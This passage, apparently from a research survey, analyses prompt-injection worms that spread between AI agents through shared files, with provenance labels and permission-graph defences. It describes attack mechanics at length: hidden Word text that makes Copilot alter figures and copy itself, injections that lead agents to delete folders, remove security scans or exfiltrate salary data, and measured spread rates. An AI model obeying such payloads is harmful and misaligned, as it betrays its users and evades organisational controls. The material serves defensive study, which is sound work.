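Flowsh uses labels instead. It records which files and websites each command actually used, combines their labels, and holds back changes to files until they pass the rules. It then stores the combined label with each changed file. If an agent writes a report after reading the contractor's text, another agent that opens the report in a later session on that computer will treat it as untrusted. *Kairos* (2026) applies the same rule to anything an agent writes. *Trident* (2026) is stricter and treats everything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted. Rules like these matter when agents write outside text into trusted folders, as the reporting agent does in Finance.

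Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with a simulated attacker that controlled everything the model wrote after reading a payload. None of the 40 attacks succeeded without human approval. This is stronger evidence than most benchmark results because it does not depend on the model resisting the attack.

In the same tests, the protection also kept the agent from completing some tasks. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. All 21 failures were in tasks that also involved confidential data, such as summarising a contractor's notes alongside internal prices. When a simulated approver made perfect decisions, completion across all the runs rose from 59% to 88%, with an average of 1.2 approval requests per completed task. An agent with almost no restrictions needed 6.7 requests for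 the same assurance. Kim and colleagues have not tested whether real people decide better when they see the labels.

### Files with many authors

Most of these experiments give each item one clear source, but an office report may combine paragraphs from several employees, a supplier's figures and text from a website. Flowsh gives the whole file a single label, so one outside contribution makes all of it untrusted, along with anything an agent writes after reading it.

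Suppose that 5% of the passages in a document store came from outsiders, and that an assistant reads ten passages for each question. If retrieval picked passages independently, the chance of reading at least one untrusted passage would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Agents would then save some of their answers as new untrusted files, raising the untrusted share of the store. Researchers call this label creep. If it goes far enough, most of the store becomes untrusted and the labels no longer help the software tell files apart.

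Labelling files by location would avoid this, but it can mark files as trusted when they shouldn't be. Microsoft and GitHub, its code-hosting service, added labels to a tool that agents use to read software projects. The tool marks content from public projects as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. In the example, the same rule would mark the contractor's report as trusted because it is in an internal folder.

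Labels can also get lost. Flowsh keeps them in one computer's file system, and programs that Flowsh doesn't control can change them. If an employee pastes the contractor's paragraph into a new memo, most systems would presumably treat the memo as the employee's own work. Exporting a file to another format or uploading it to another vendor's product could also remove the label. A system can treat every unlabelled file as untrusted, but this makes label creep worse.

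Software might try to recover a lost origin by matching text against known sources. *AGATE* (2026) found that such checks work poorly when an agent rewrites a detail or reuses content legitimately, both of which are common in office work. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned agent memories, cites an argument by Louck that an attacker can hide an untrusted origin by getting the agent to summarise the text. Louck concludes that a system must attach the origin when it first stores the text. That would help with new files, but a company may already have years of documents whose origins nobody recorded.

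### Finer labels and endorsement

The main reply to mixed authorship is to label passages instead of files. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) deals with a similar mixture on computer screens. Distrusting the whole screen would make an agent useless, so the paper's method hides only the regions it cannot trust. It still shows any item that fully matches one of 24 patterns, such as a price or a date, because text in that form cannot express an instruction. An office document's editing history could supply labels for each passage, although it would usually credit pasted text to the person who pasted it.

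Another reply is endorsement, which means relabelling untrusted text as trusted. This is safest when the text can take only a few values. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent assigns an untrusted email one of n fixed categories. The attacker can influence at most log₂ n bits, or three bits for eight categories. Trident allows a similar exception for payment amounts, which may come from an untrusted invoice if they stay under a cap.

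People can also endorse text. For example, an employee might read the contractor's report and mark it as safe for agents. *PerMIT* (2026), which offers machine-checked proofs about agents' memories, assumes that users approve a value only if they intend exactly that value. This is demanding, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. *PerMIT* also assumes that the approval screen shows exactly what the agent will use. Someone who reads a document in a word processor could miss hidden text and endorse the payload along with the report.

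A company does not have to label every source before it starts. *APPA* (2026) keeps a list of unlabelled sources and allows an action only if it would still be safe once someone filled in the missing labels. The agent can do more as people add labels.

These replies work well for invoices, calendar entries and other structured data, where software can limit what each field contains. They are less convincing for long reports, where useful information and hostile instructions may both be ordinary sentences. They also do not settle what an agent should do when a user tells it to act on Alice's email. The labels can identify Alice as the source, but someone still has to decide how much authority she should have.

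### Labels in current products

Microsoft has built parts of this approach into its developer products. FIDES comes with Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, but the feature is described as experimental and is available only for Python. Once an untrusted item enters an agent's input, FIDES treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer removes the item. GitHub's command-line programming agent has an experimental setting that checks labels for some tools, and customers can switch on labels in the tool that reads GitHub projects.

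These features attach labels to what an agent reads during a run. Microsoft does not describe a label that stays with a Word file in SharePoint and follows its text from one agent to the next. *SafeFlow* (2026), a research system, copies labels across messages and retrieval between several agents. Products from different vendors would need a common label format to do this. Microsoft plans to propose one for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

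*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four major AI vendors provided cryptographic proof of where the documents in their retrieval stores came from. Their products can list the files behind an answer, which may help investigators after an attack, but a file's name does not show who wrote each passage. A company that wants trust labels to follow shared documents across all its agents would probably have to build much of the system itself.

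## The view that shared files spread an attack like an infection

Limits on authority and checks on where text came from mostly protect one agent during one task. Muruaga's theorem covers a single chain of delegation, and AuthGraph does not follow text from one agent to another. An attack can spread to other agents and tasks if agents write files as well as read them.

In the earlier example, the reporting agent might copy the contractor's payload into its report in Finance. Any restrictions on that agent end with its session, but the report remains, and the next agent to read it may copy the payload again.

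Supporters of the infection view therefore want companies to defend agents and files together, as public health officials protect a population and not just individual patients. An agent that ignores a payload protects its own user but leaves the poisoned file in place for the next reader. Even a payload that usually fails can spread if enough agents read each copy. If it hijacks one reader in ten, and each hijacked agent writes a file that 30 others open, each hijack leads to three more on average.

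In this view, the reproduction number, or R, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of further agents that one hijacked agent hijacks through the copies it makes. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak without making every agent safe. Cutting R from 1.6 to 0.8, for example, would be enough, even though many agents would still obey the payload if they read it.

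### Morris II and later worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The Morris worm disabled about a tenth of the Internet in 1988, and in 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named an attack on AI email assistants Morris II after it. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* explains that Morris II uses a prompt that makes a model repeat the prompt in its output. Another model that reads this output may then repeat the prompt too.

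The researchers tested this in a laboratory on an email system they had built. Nassi describes two versions in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. In one, the payload arrives as text in an email, which the recipient's assistant stores in its retrieval database. When the assistant later retrieves that email to help write an answer, the payload makes the model (GPT-4 or Gemini Pro) include private data from other emails. The answer goes to a new contact, whose assistant stores it too. In the other version, the attacker hides the payload in an image, and the assistant forwards the message to other people.

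Later worms also change an agent's settings. In *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a message in a shared channel gets an agent to edit its configuration file. The agent's software loads that file at the start of every session and treats the contents as authoritative, so the agent never reconsiders the instruction. The agent then adds the payload to its messages in the channel. An agent that refuses once may comply later if the request is worded differently. Two versions of the attack pass on the payload as a web page or a skill package. No model has to rewrite the payload in these versions, so the copies stay almost perfect even after many transfers between agents.

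Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a worm that stores its payload in files and moves between different agent products without human action. They argue that letting an agent read something can be more dangerous than letting it write. Conventional data-protection rules mainly restrict who can change a file, because reading a file does not normally change the reader. But an agent can be hijacked by what it reads, so a company that controls only who may edit its important folders leaves that step unprotected.

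### A worm in Microsoft Word

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that a payload could copy itself through Copilot for Word, an ordinary office product. Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft in March 2026 and published it on 28 July in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026).

The attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later gives Copilot as source material. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Måløy used white, eight-point text. Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to the model, so Copilot reads the hidden lines as easily as the rest. One instruction is to alter figures in the document Copilot is writing, and another is to copy the hidden text into that document.

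Måløy gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee asks Copilot to draft a financial report from it. Copilot changes some of the company's internal figures and copies the hidden text from the analysis into the report, which the employee shares. When a colleague uses that report to write another, the same thing happens again without the website or the original analysis.

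Microsoft tried two mitigations. On 3 April it released a new editing mode called Edit with Copilot, and six days later Måløy confirmed that the original payload no longer worked. That same day, Måløy got past the new mode by changing the payload's task to manipulating financial figures. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6, the model family that OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's injections.

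Måløy twice extended the usual 90-day wait and published 144 days after the first report, withholding the payload because the attack still worked. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* also reported that the attack had survived both the patch and the upgrade. It is unclear whether Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Måløy found no way for customers to remove the risk completely, but advised them to treat outside documents as untrusted and to check both the source files and Copilot's drafts. Reading a source file on screen would not reveal white text on a white page.

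The attack needed no server, stolen password or unusual settings, which makes it the best evidence that self-copying can work in commercial office software. It is much weaker evidence of how far an outbreak would spread, because En Klype Salt gives no success rate and the payload moves only when a person chooses a file containing it as source material.

### OpenAI's self-copying injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published the post *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found such injections in June in simulated tasks that the company uses for training and evaluation.

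In the simplest case, an injection in an email made the assistant answering it reply in Spanish and quote the message in full, so the injection went out with the reply. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes more harmful injections. A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Another injection made an agent remove a security scan from a build script, the instructions a computer follows to assemble a program. In a longer attack, a series of Slack messages gradually drew an agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

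CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade publication's report on OpenAI's post, quotes the company as saying that it had made copying a goal for these injections. To succeed, an injection had to make the target repeat it somewhere others could see. The finding therefore shows that an automated search can produce self-copying text when someone asks for it. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a study of spread between assistants, says the injections "emerged" during training, which could wrongly suggest that nobody was looking for them.

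OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. Cross also notes that the published examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it along. The agents in the email and file cases used research models based on the small GPT-5.4-mini, and the agent in the Slack case used GPT-5.5. OpenAI now includes self-copying among the goals it sets for GPT-Red, and expects future models to resist it better because their training will include it.

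### Assistants connected only by files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how an attack spreads from agent to agent. It simulates groups of people who each have their own assistant, with a private workspace and a memory file that persists between sessions. The assistants cannot message each other or read each other's memories. They affect each other only when their users exchange files.

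Suppose Alice asks her assistant to read a poisoned report and, some time later, to write a handover note for Bob. To reach Bob's assistant, the attack has to survive several steps:

1. Alice's assistant reads the report and saves two things in its memory, the attacker's goal and an instruction to pass it on.
2. When Alice asks for the handover note, the assistant recalls both and adds them to the note, although her request has nothing to do with them.
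3. Bob asks his assistant to read the note, and that assistant saves the same two things.

Alice's assistant is the first hop and Bob's is the second. The attacker's goals ranged from planting a false claim that the user prefers Coca-Cola to repeatedly running software the attacker chose.

The main tests used 36 settings, drawn from customer support, software engineering, healthcare operations, home life, social gatherings and personal productivity. Each had three to 12 people, who exchanged files on a fixed schedule over 10 to 20 time steps. The researchers planted one poisoned file and ran each setting twice with each of four models. Every assistant in a run used the same model in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Another language model then checked the assistants' memories and files for the attacker's goal.

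The researchers also built three larger settings, each with 30 people and up to 60 time steps, and planted three poisoned files in each. They ran these once per model. The results were as follows, with R calculated for agents hijacked in the first 15 steps of the larger settings:

| Model | Kept the attacker's goal | Could also pass it on | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Hijacked in larger settings | Early R |
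|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

Many agents kept the goal but reworded the copying instruction so much that it stopped working, which is why the figures in the second column are lower than those in the first. These agents can still harm their own users, for example by putting a false statement into every document they write.

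The figures for the fourth hop understate how long the attack could have lasted, because many simulations ended while it was still spreading. The researchers corrected for this with a method from medical statistics for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They then estimated p, the chance that an attack which has reached one hop will reach the next. If S(h) is the share of runs that reach at least hop h, then

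S(h) = S(1) × p^(h−1).

For GPT-5.6 Luna, p was 0.71, so the share of surviving attacks halved about every two hops. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, p was 0.98, so the attack hardly weakened. The longest chain, through eight assistants, occurred with Kimi K2.6, one of the two more resistant models.

Dangerous goals spread less easily than harmless-looking preferences and are apparently harder to plant in an assistant's memory, at least with the better-defended models. The researchers repeated the main tests with goals such as switching off a security control, stealing data or falsifying a financial record. The share of agents that kept the goal fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but only from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Luna's attacks reached a fourth hop in only 8% of the runs with dangerous goals.

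### Encounter and conversion

A clean agent becomes hijacked only if it opens a file that contains the payload and then adopts the attacker's goal. *Share-Borne AI Virus* calls the first probability encounter and the second conversion, so that for a single read

chance of a hijack = encounter × conversion.

Conversion was high, from 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.00 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Encounter was much lower, between 0.18 and 0.55. When an agent escaped, it was usually because the file it opened was clean, and the attack spread as fast as people exchanged files. In the larger settings, it reached about one new agent every two time steps.

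The researchers conclude that, after the first hijack, spread depends more on how often agents encounter infected files than on whether a model resists each one. That would weaken the case for solving the problem through training, but the model also affects how often agents encounter the payload, because a hijacked agent has to write it into a new file before other agents can find it there. Hijacked agents running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek V4 Pro put the attacker's goal into 83% to 86% of the files they wrote, while those running GPT-5.6 Luna or Kimi K2.6 did so about half as often. A model that leaves the payload out of the files it writes slows an outbreak even if the payload is already in its memory.

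The conversion rates are also high partly because the researchers revised each payload until it reached a second agent in more than half of the development runs. A payload that an attacker wrote once and never tested would presumably convert fewer of the agents that read it.

A poisoned file can keep spreading an attack after one agent resists it. In one run with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first assistant to read a poisoned file did not adopt the goal, but the file stayed in use, and the three other assistants that read it later were all hijacked. Those three and the agents downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 hijacks. This is the clearest support for removing the file even after an agent has handled it safely.

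### Superspreading

In the larger settings, R was between 1.3 and 2.1 for every model early on, then fell below 1 as fewer clean agents remained. The early estimates rest on only 19 to 30 hijacks per model, and a single agent can change them a great deal. Without one Kimi K2.6 agent that hijacked 19 others, that model's early R would have been about 1.4 instead of 2.1.

The number of agents each hijacked agent went on to hijack also varied widely around the average. Of the hijacked agents, 53% hijacked nobody else, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. Epidemiologists call this pattern superspreading. It is partly due to timing, because agents hijacked near the end of a run have little time to pass the attack on. But among agents hijacked by step 30, the most prolific fifth still caused 62%.

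*Share-Borne AI Virus* measures this unevenness with a dispersion parameter, k. It fits a negative binomial distribution to the number of agents that each hijacked agent goes on to hijack. The variance of that distribution is

R + R²/k,

so a small k means that most agents pass on nothing while a few pass on a great deal. Estimates for SARS and COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. Kimi K2.6 had a k of 0.37 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.62, but GPT-5.6 Luna had a value above 1,000, which indicates no superspreading. No Luna agent hijacked more than three others. Superspreading is therefore not a general law of shared files.

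The three agents that spread the attack most hijacked 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each had its files read by more agents than any other in its run. Well-connected agents like these were about as easy to hijack as the rest. Among agents that had at least five tasks, the attack eventually reached 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others. The well-connected ones spread the attack further because more agents read what they wrote after they were hijacked.

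Often a single file led to most of the hijacks in a run. In one DeepSeek V4 Pro run, a file written at step 5 hijacked 14 agents over the next 41 steps. Counting the agents that those 14 hijacked in turn, the file led to 22 of the run's 30 hijacks. This file was unusual, since half of all infected files that hijacked a reader did so within about three steps of being written. The case suggests that a company with limited time should check its most widely read files first.

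### What the attack depended on

The main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed a server run by the attacker. Besides the attack's goal, each hijacked assistant stored an instruction to send every new document to that server, which inserted a clean copy of the payload and returned the file. The payload therefore did not deteriorate from one hop to the next, even if an assistant forgot or paraphrased part of it. The server also received the contents of the documents, and between 96% and 100% of hijacked assistants sent it at least one.

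The researchers object that the server did not do the copying. In the logs they examined, the assistant had written the goal and the upload command into its draft before it contacted the server. That is a fair reply to the claim that the attack is a simple file relay, but the server still matters, because an assistant that cannot contact unknown websites cannot use it. Many companies already restrict such connections, though OpenClaw allows them by default.

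The researchers also had the advantage of developing a separate payload for each model. An AI agent proposed revisions, tested them on 12 development settings and studied the failures, and people stepped in when it got stuck. This took 109 test runs and $1.71 in target-model fees for GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 runs and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These sums exclude the cost of the AI agent that ran the search, but they are small for a serious attacker. The difference between them supports OpenAI's argument that better training makes attacks more expensive.

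The researchers tried a fifth model, Grok 4.6, and stopped after 571 runs to save money. By then the payload was reaching a second agent about 20% of the time. They expect that a longer search would have succeeded, because the attack on Luna had been doing worse at a similar point. But Luna's curve alone is not enough to show that Grok's would have followed it. The researchers also did not test the strongest assistants available.

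The settings were also artificial. The researchers generated the people and schedules by computer and made sure the attack could spread. In the 36 smaller settings, the files could carry it from the first agent to every other. In the larger ones, between 65% and 80% of agents were within three hops of a poisoned file, and at least two independent routes led to each agent. They chose these limits so that outbreaks would neither die out at once nor trivially reach everyone. An R above 1 is partly a result of that choice, so it would be a mistake to apply the measured range to a real company.

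Earlier evidence for this kind of spread is mixed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites EVOMAL, a 2026 study of coding agents in which a similar cycle through social media posts never reached a second hop. It also cites a report of 506 posts containing injections for AI readers, which appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Those posts show that people plant such text where agents will read it, but not that it spreads from one agent to another.

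### Copying without a server

The researchers also tested a version in which the assistant has to remember and reproduce the whole payload by itself. They ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, twice in each of 30 settings.

The attack was much weaker. The poisoned file hijacked at least one assistant in 38% of runs, and 21% of all assistants ended up with both the goal and a working copying instruction. The attack reached a second hop in 30% of runs, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%. This test used a different model from the main tests, so the missing server may not explain the whole difference.

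When the payload stopped spreading, it was mostly because an assistant left it out of a new file. Assistants that had the payload in memory omitted it from 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop, and from about 65% at the next two. When they included it, they usually copied it well, and the instruction to pass it on survived word for word in 72% to 80% of infected files. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a language model to garble the text gradually.

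The type of work seemed to matter too. The attack reached a second agent in half of the healthcare runs but only a tenth of the personal productivity runs. The researchers suggest that the payload fits naturally into the structured briefings that healthcare staff often hand to one another. Each type of work had only about ten runs, so the ranking could easily change with more runs.

They call these results a lower bound because they spent little effort on the version without a server. They searched for a better payload, but every revision did worse than the original. A more determined attacker might do better, and Måløy's attack on Word shows that a payload can copy itself without a server in a real product. But no one has measured R for this version, and the range of 1.3 to 2.1 applies only to the attack with the server.

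### Screening what agents remember

In these attacks, an assistant has to save the copying instruction before spreading it, so a company could check each new memory before the assistant stores it. The researchers tested this by asking Jev, a commercial classifier that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, whether a list of memories showed signs of prompt injection.

Jev flagged all 104 lists from hijacked agents and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 lists to which the researchers had added a legitimate instruction, such as a user's request that the assistant always confirm the total before ordering. They then changed the question to whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. False alarms fell to four of the 24, and Jev still caught every list from the main attack. It also caught 11 of 12 lists in which the researchers had presented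 the payload in a different style.

False statements were harder to detect. When the researchers removed the instructions and left only the attacker's false statement about the user, asking the original question detected one list in five. Blocking the instruction should stop an assistant from spreading the attack, but the user may still get documents that contain the false statement.

These scores come from saved memories, and nobody has run the classifier during an outbreak to see how far R would fall. The researchers had a language model reword some of the payloads, and Jev caught all 12 reworded versions. But they did not let an attacker repeatedly revise a payload against Jev's answers, the method Nasr and colleagues used to defeat most of the defences they studied. A check on memory probably would not have stopped the attack on Word, where Copilot copied the hidden text directly from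 one document into another.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends two further measures but doesn't test them. A company could restrict which websites an assistant may contact, or ask the user before the assistant uploads anything to a new one. Either measure would hinder the version of the attack that relies on a server, but not the serverless version. To counter that version, the company would have to screen the shared files. Cross suggests requiring a person to approve any action that overwrites shared files, but this would bring back the problem of approval fatigue.

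### How well the comparison with disease works

Comparing the attack to an infection explains results that are puzzling if you look at each agent separately. A model's users can suffer an outbreak even if the model resists the payload at first, because the payload stays in the file, where the same model may later follow it or another agent may read it. The comparison also explains why checking a few widely read files might achieve more than checking many obscure ones.

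The comparison with infection becomes misleading when people borrow the simplest epidemic models as well as the vocabulary. Those models assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. This might be a reasonable approximation for agents in a single chat channel, where *AgentWorm* spreads, because they can all see every message. It doesn't suit a company's files. A payroll report may have three readers and a travel policy thousands, and an agent can't be hijacked by a file in a folder it never opens. A projection that assumes equal contact would generally predict fast exponential growth, but in the 30-agent settings the number of hijacked agents rose in roughly a straight line, even though R began above 1.

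There is also no simple way yet to correct such a projection. The researchers compared the spread in their 36 smaller settings with nine features of each setting, including the number of people, the density of connections and the number of readers per file. None of the features predicted the spread when the four models were combined. Who read which file, and when, seemed to matter more. But all the smaller networks were random graphs without pronounced hubs, so this does not rule out a larger effect in a company where everyone reads the same few documents.

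Unlike a disease, an attack also has a person behind it who can watch the results and change the payload. Måløy did so on the day that Microsoft's first mitigation proved effective, and a criminal could do the same. R may therefore rise suddenly after defenders have measured it. But a company can search its files, delete copies and replace the model behind every agent at once, while a health service has no equivalent measures for its patients.

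The number of hijacked agents is also a poor measure of harm. Twenty hijacked assistants that can only read the canteen menu matter less than one that belongs to the finance director. An attacker who can place a file where everyone will read it hardly needs a payload that spreads. If no agent copies the file, R is zero, but the file can still hijack every agent that opens it.

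## Which permission graphs make the damage worse

The harm a poisoned file can do depends largely on who can write to it, whose agents read it, and what those agents can then write and send. Companies usually set these permissions one agent at a time, but limits on individual agents often do not add up to a limit on the whole system.

### Two agents and one folder

Suppose a company uses two agents for recruitment. Agent A reads applicants' CVs, compares them with the personnel records of current staff, and writes notes in a shared folder. Agent B reads the notes and emails applicants to arrange interviews. Neither agent has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. A reads outsiders' text and private data but cannot send anything out. B can send email, but it reads only internal notes and cannot open the personnel records.

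Together, A and B have the whole trifecta. An applicant could hide instructions in a CV that make A copy staff salaries into its notes, along with a request to email them to a certain address. B reads the notes and may follow the request. If B's ordinary job includes forwarding notes to applicants, the attacker doesn't need to hijack B.

The path has five edges:

| Edge | Type | What the company loses by cutting it |
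|---|---|---|
| CVs → A | Read | A can no longer assess applicants |
| Personnel records → A | Read | A can't compare applicants with current staff |
| A → shared notes | Write | A recruiter has to copy A's assessments into the notes |
| Shared notes → B | Read | B needs the interview details from somewhere else |
| B → outside | Send | A recruiter has to send every email |

The theft needs all five edges, so cutting any one of them stops it. The fourth is probably the easiest to cut, because recruiters could keep A's notes for themselves and give B only a list of names and interview times.

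Each cut stops a particular harm, though, and may leave others. If A loses access to the personnel records, the salaries are safe, but a payload could still travel through the notes and make B send phishing emails. None of the last three cuts would stop a CV from distorting A's assessment of the applicant.

A would break Meta's Rule of Two, because writing notes counts as changing state. But a company could follow the rule and still have the same problem. Suppose it moves access to the personnel records from A to B. A now reads untrusted text and writes the notes, while B reads private data and sends email. Each agent has only two of the three properties, yet a payload that A copies into the notes could make B send out the records.

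### Minimal cut sets

Most companies have more than one path to the same harm. Suppose that Agent C also reads the shared notes, and that it uploads files to a payroll contractor's website where the attacker has an account. In the original arrangement, the theft now requires

A poisoned CV can lead to a leak of records if agent A can read both the CVs and the records and can write to the notes. The leak also requires that agent B or agent C can both read the notes and send data outside.

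Keeping the notes from B is no longer enough, because there is another path out through C. A cut set is a set of edges whose removal breaks every path to a given harm. It is minimal if restoring any of its edges would reopen a path. This graph has seven minimal cut sets. Three consist of a single edge, which is either one of A's two read edges or its write edge. The other four each combine one of B's two edges with one of C's. Removing both of B's edges takes away two permissions without preventing the harm, since C's path stays open.

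*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* applies this method to a scenario in which a hidden rule makes many agents delete their company's files. A control outside the model that reliably refuses the deletions would be a cut set by itself. Without such a control, the company would have to block both the message that triggers the rule and any attack that hijacked agents may pass directly to others. According to the paper, some cut sets are easier to write down than to enforce. For example, ensuring that no agent ever holds a hidden rule would work, but nobody can check that with certainty.

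Finding the cheapest cut set is difficult in a large company. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* treats it as a hitting-set problem, in which one must choose the cheapest collection of cuts that touches every dangerous chain. No known method solves all large problems of this kind quickly, and designers may not be able to list every chain in the first place. The paper therefore assigns a fixed cut to each kind of file:

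- For configuration files that an agent treats as authoritative, it blocks untrusted writes.
- For ordinary working files, it allows the write but keeps tainted files away from agents with powerful tools.
- For memory, it lets an agent store untrusted text but not load it automatically in later sessions.
- For outside material that an agent has to read, it removes risky abilities after the reading.

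*PACE* (2026) avoids much of the difficulty by calculating a cut just before each tool call. At that moment the system can cut only the flows that belong to the current call, so it can either block the whole call or cut the dangerous flows into the call's arguments. This makes the calculation easy but leaves the underlying permissions unchanged.

### Why separate checks are not enough

The recruitment example is invented, but researchers have found similar failures in real software. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes one reported by Snyk Labs, a security research group. An agent was connected to two tool servers, one for fetching web content and one for converting files into plain text. Hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent read local files with the second server and send them out through the first, even though each tool call looked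 valid by itself.

One response is to ban dangerous combinations of capabilities. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) lists ten, including reading files combined with sending data out. The list covers what an agent can do but not whether it reads untrusted content, and a company whose agents share files can't assume they read only trusted content.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied the problem within a single agent in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task in which the user had agreed to a limited amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but in 22 of 60 runs the total went over the limit. With a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose, the agent still went over in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every failure and blocked no legitimate runs. Gemma 4 never went over the limit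 even without a guard, so whether this weakness causes harm also depends on the model.

They also prove that some violations can't be detected by any check that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Their example is an assistant that may reveal which calendar slots are free but not why the others are busy. Suppose the assistant offers one free slot when a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and a different slot when that period is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable by itself, and the leak shows only when the two runs are compared, so a check that looks at one run at a time can't flag either without raising a false alarm.

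Nine language models that reviewed these runs step by step almost never objected. When they saw both runs together, eight of them flagged the leak every time, and the ninth flagged it in 17 of 30 cases. A company could prevent this leak by cutting a read edge. If the assistant sees only which slots are free, its offers cannot depend on why the others are taken.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tests the version with several agents. The researchers split protected information into fragments that would each pass their own check, then spread them across messages, agents or stored files. When reviewers saw only their own fragments, 86% of the forbidden actions went through. When one reviewer saw all the fragments, none did, and permitted uses continued as before. Because the researchers designed the fragments to pass, the 86% shows that the mechanism works but not how often it occurs in ordinary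 business. In another experiment, agents recovered forbidden information in only three of 60 paired trials.

Software can get some of this wider view by tracking where text came from. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) gives a proof for a case almost identical to the recruitment example. If A reads sensitive data and then writes a file, the data's label passes through the file to B, and the system blocks B's next attempt to use the network. The block remains until someone with authority redacts or releases the file. The proof covers only channels that the system controls, so it would not help if an employee pasted the notes into an email. In the recruitment example, B would also be unable to arrange interviews after reading one sensitive note.

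Dividing work between agents can also make a system safer if little information can pass between them. In a design from *L3M* (2026), a private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access, while a research agent can search for papers but can't open the project. The private agent sends the research agent a question of at most k bytes, so nothing the research agent sends out can reveal more than k bytes of information about the code.

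A shared folder has no such limit, because A can write any amount to it. In the recruitment example, the company could replace the notes with a form that holds 20 bytes for each interview. A full salary list would not fit, but a single salary would, and 500 forms could carry 10,000 bytes. The company would therefore need to limit the total as well as the size of each form. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on the total. Its limit also covers only what leaks out, not hostile instructions that the researcher might send back.

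### Folders with many writers and many readers

Fan-out is worst in a folder that many people can write to and nearly everyone can read. If a folder has 200 writers and 1,000 readers, there are 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 ways for one person's text to reach another person's agent. Splitting it into ten team folders, each with 20 writers and 100 readers, would cut that to 20,000. An attacker who stole one writer's password could then reach 100 readers instead of 1,000.

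Reducing the number of writers is often less disruptive than reducing the number of readers. A company may want everyone to read its travel policy, but only two or three people need to edit it. With two writers and 1,000 readers, the number of routes falls to 2,000 and everyone can still read the policy. This does not help with folders for joint projects, where most readers also need to write.

Oversharing confidential files causes a different problem. If someone shares a salary file with the whole company, an attacker can steal it by hijacking an intern's assistant instead of the finance director's. Before companies had agents, such a file might have sat unnoticed in an obscure folder for years, but a hijacked assistant can search for it by subject. If everyone can also edit the file, it can both carry the malicious instructions and be what the attacker steals.

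Cleaning up such permissions once is unlikely to be enough. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) points out that companies grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, but assign work by task, which may change every hour. Kanchi argues that no organisation can rewrite its access rules for each task, so agents will usually have wider permissions than their current work requires. OpenAI's short-lived credentials are an attempt to fit access to each task.

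### Agents that carry text into trusted folders

An agent that reads from an untrusted folder and writes to a trusted one lets outsiders influence what goes into the trusted folder. In the earlier example, the reporting agent has a read edge from Projects and a write edge into Finance, which together give the contractor almost the same power as permission to write in Finance.

The danger grows if the next agent has more power. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads text messages and can ask a second agent to change a phone's settings. A malicious message tells the first agent to have the second one remove an app. The paper's system detects such attacks by building a graph of users, agents, tools and databases as information moves between them. It resets the graph at the end of each round, so it would presumably miss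 an instruction left in a file and read the next day.

The type of file also matters, so two write edges that look identical on a permission graph can carry very different risks. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers developed payloads that spread between agents, mostly through a file that each agent can edit and that its software loads into its standing instructions. A payload was much less likely to spread at the next step when the hijacked agent stored it in some other file. A company that can remove only a few write edges should start with those into files that agents load automatically.

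### Loops

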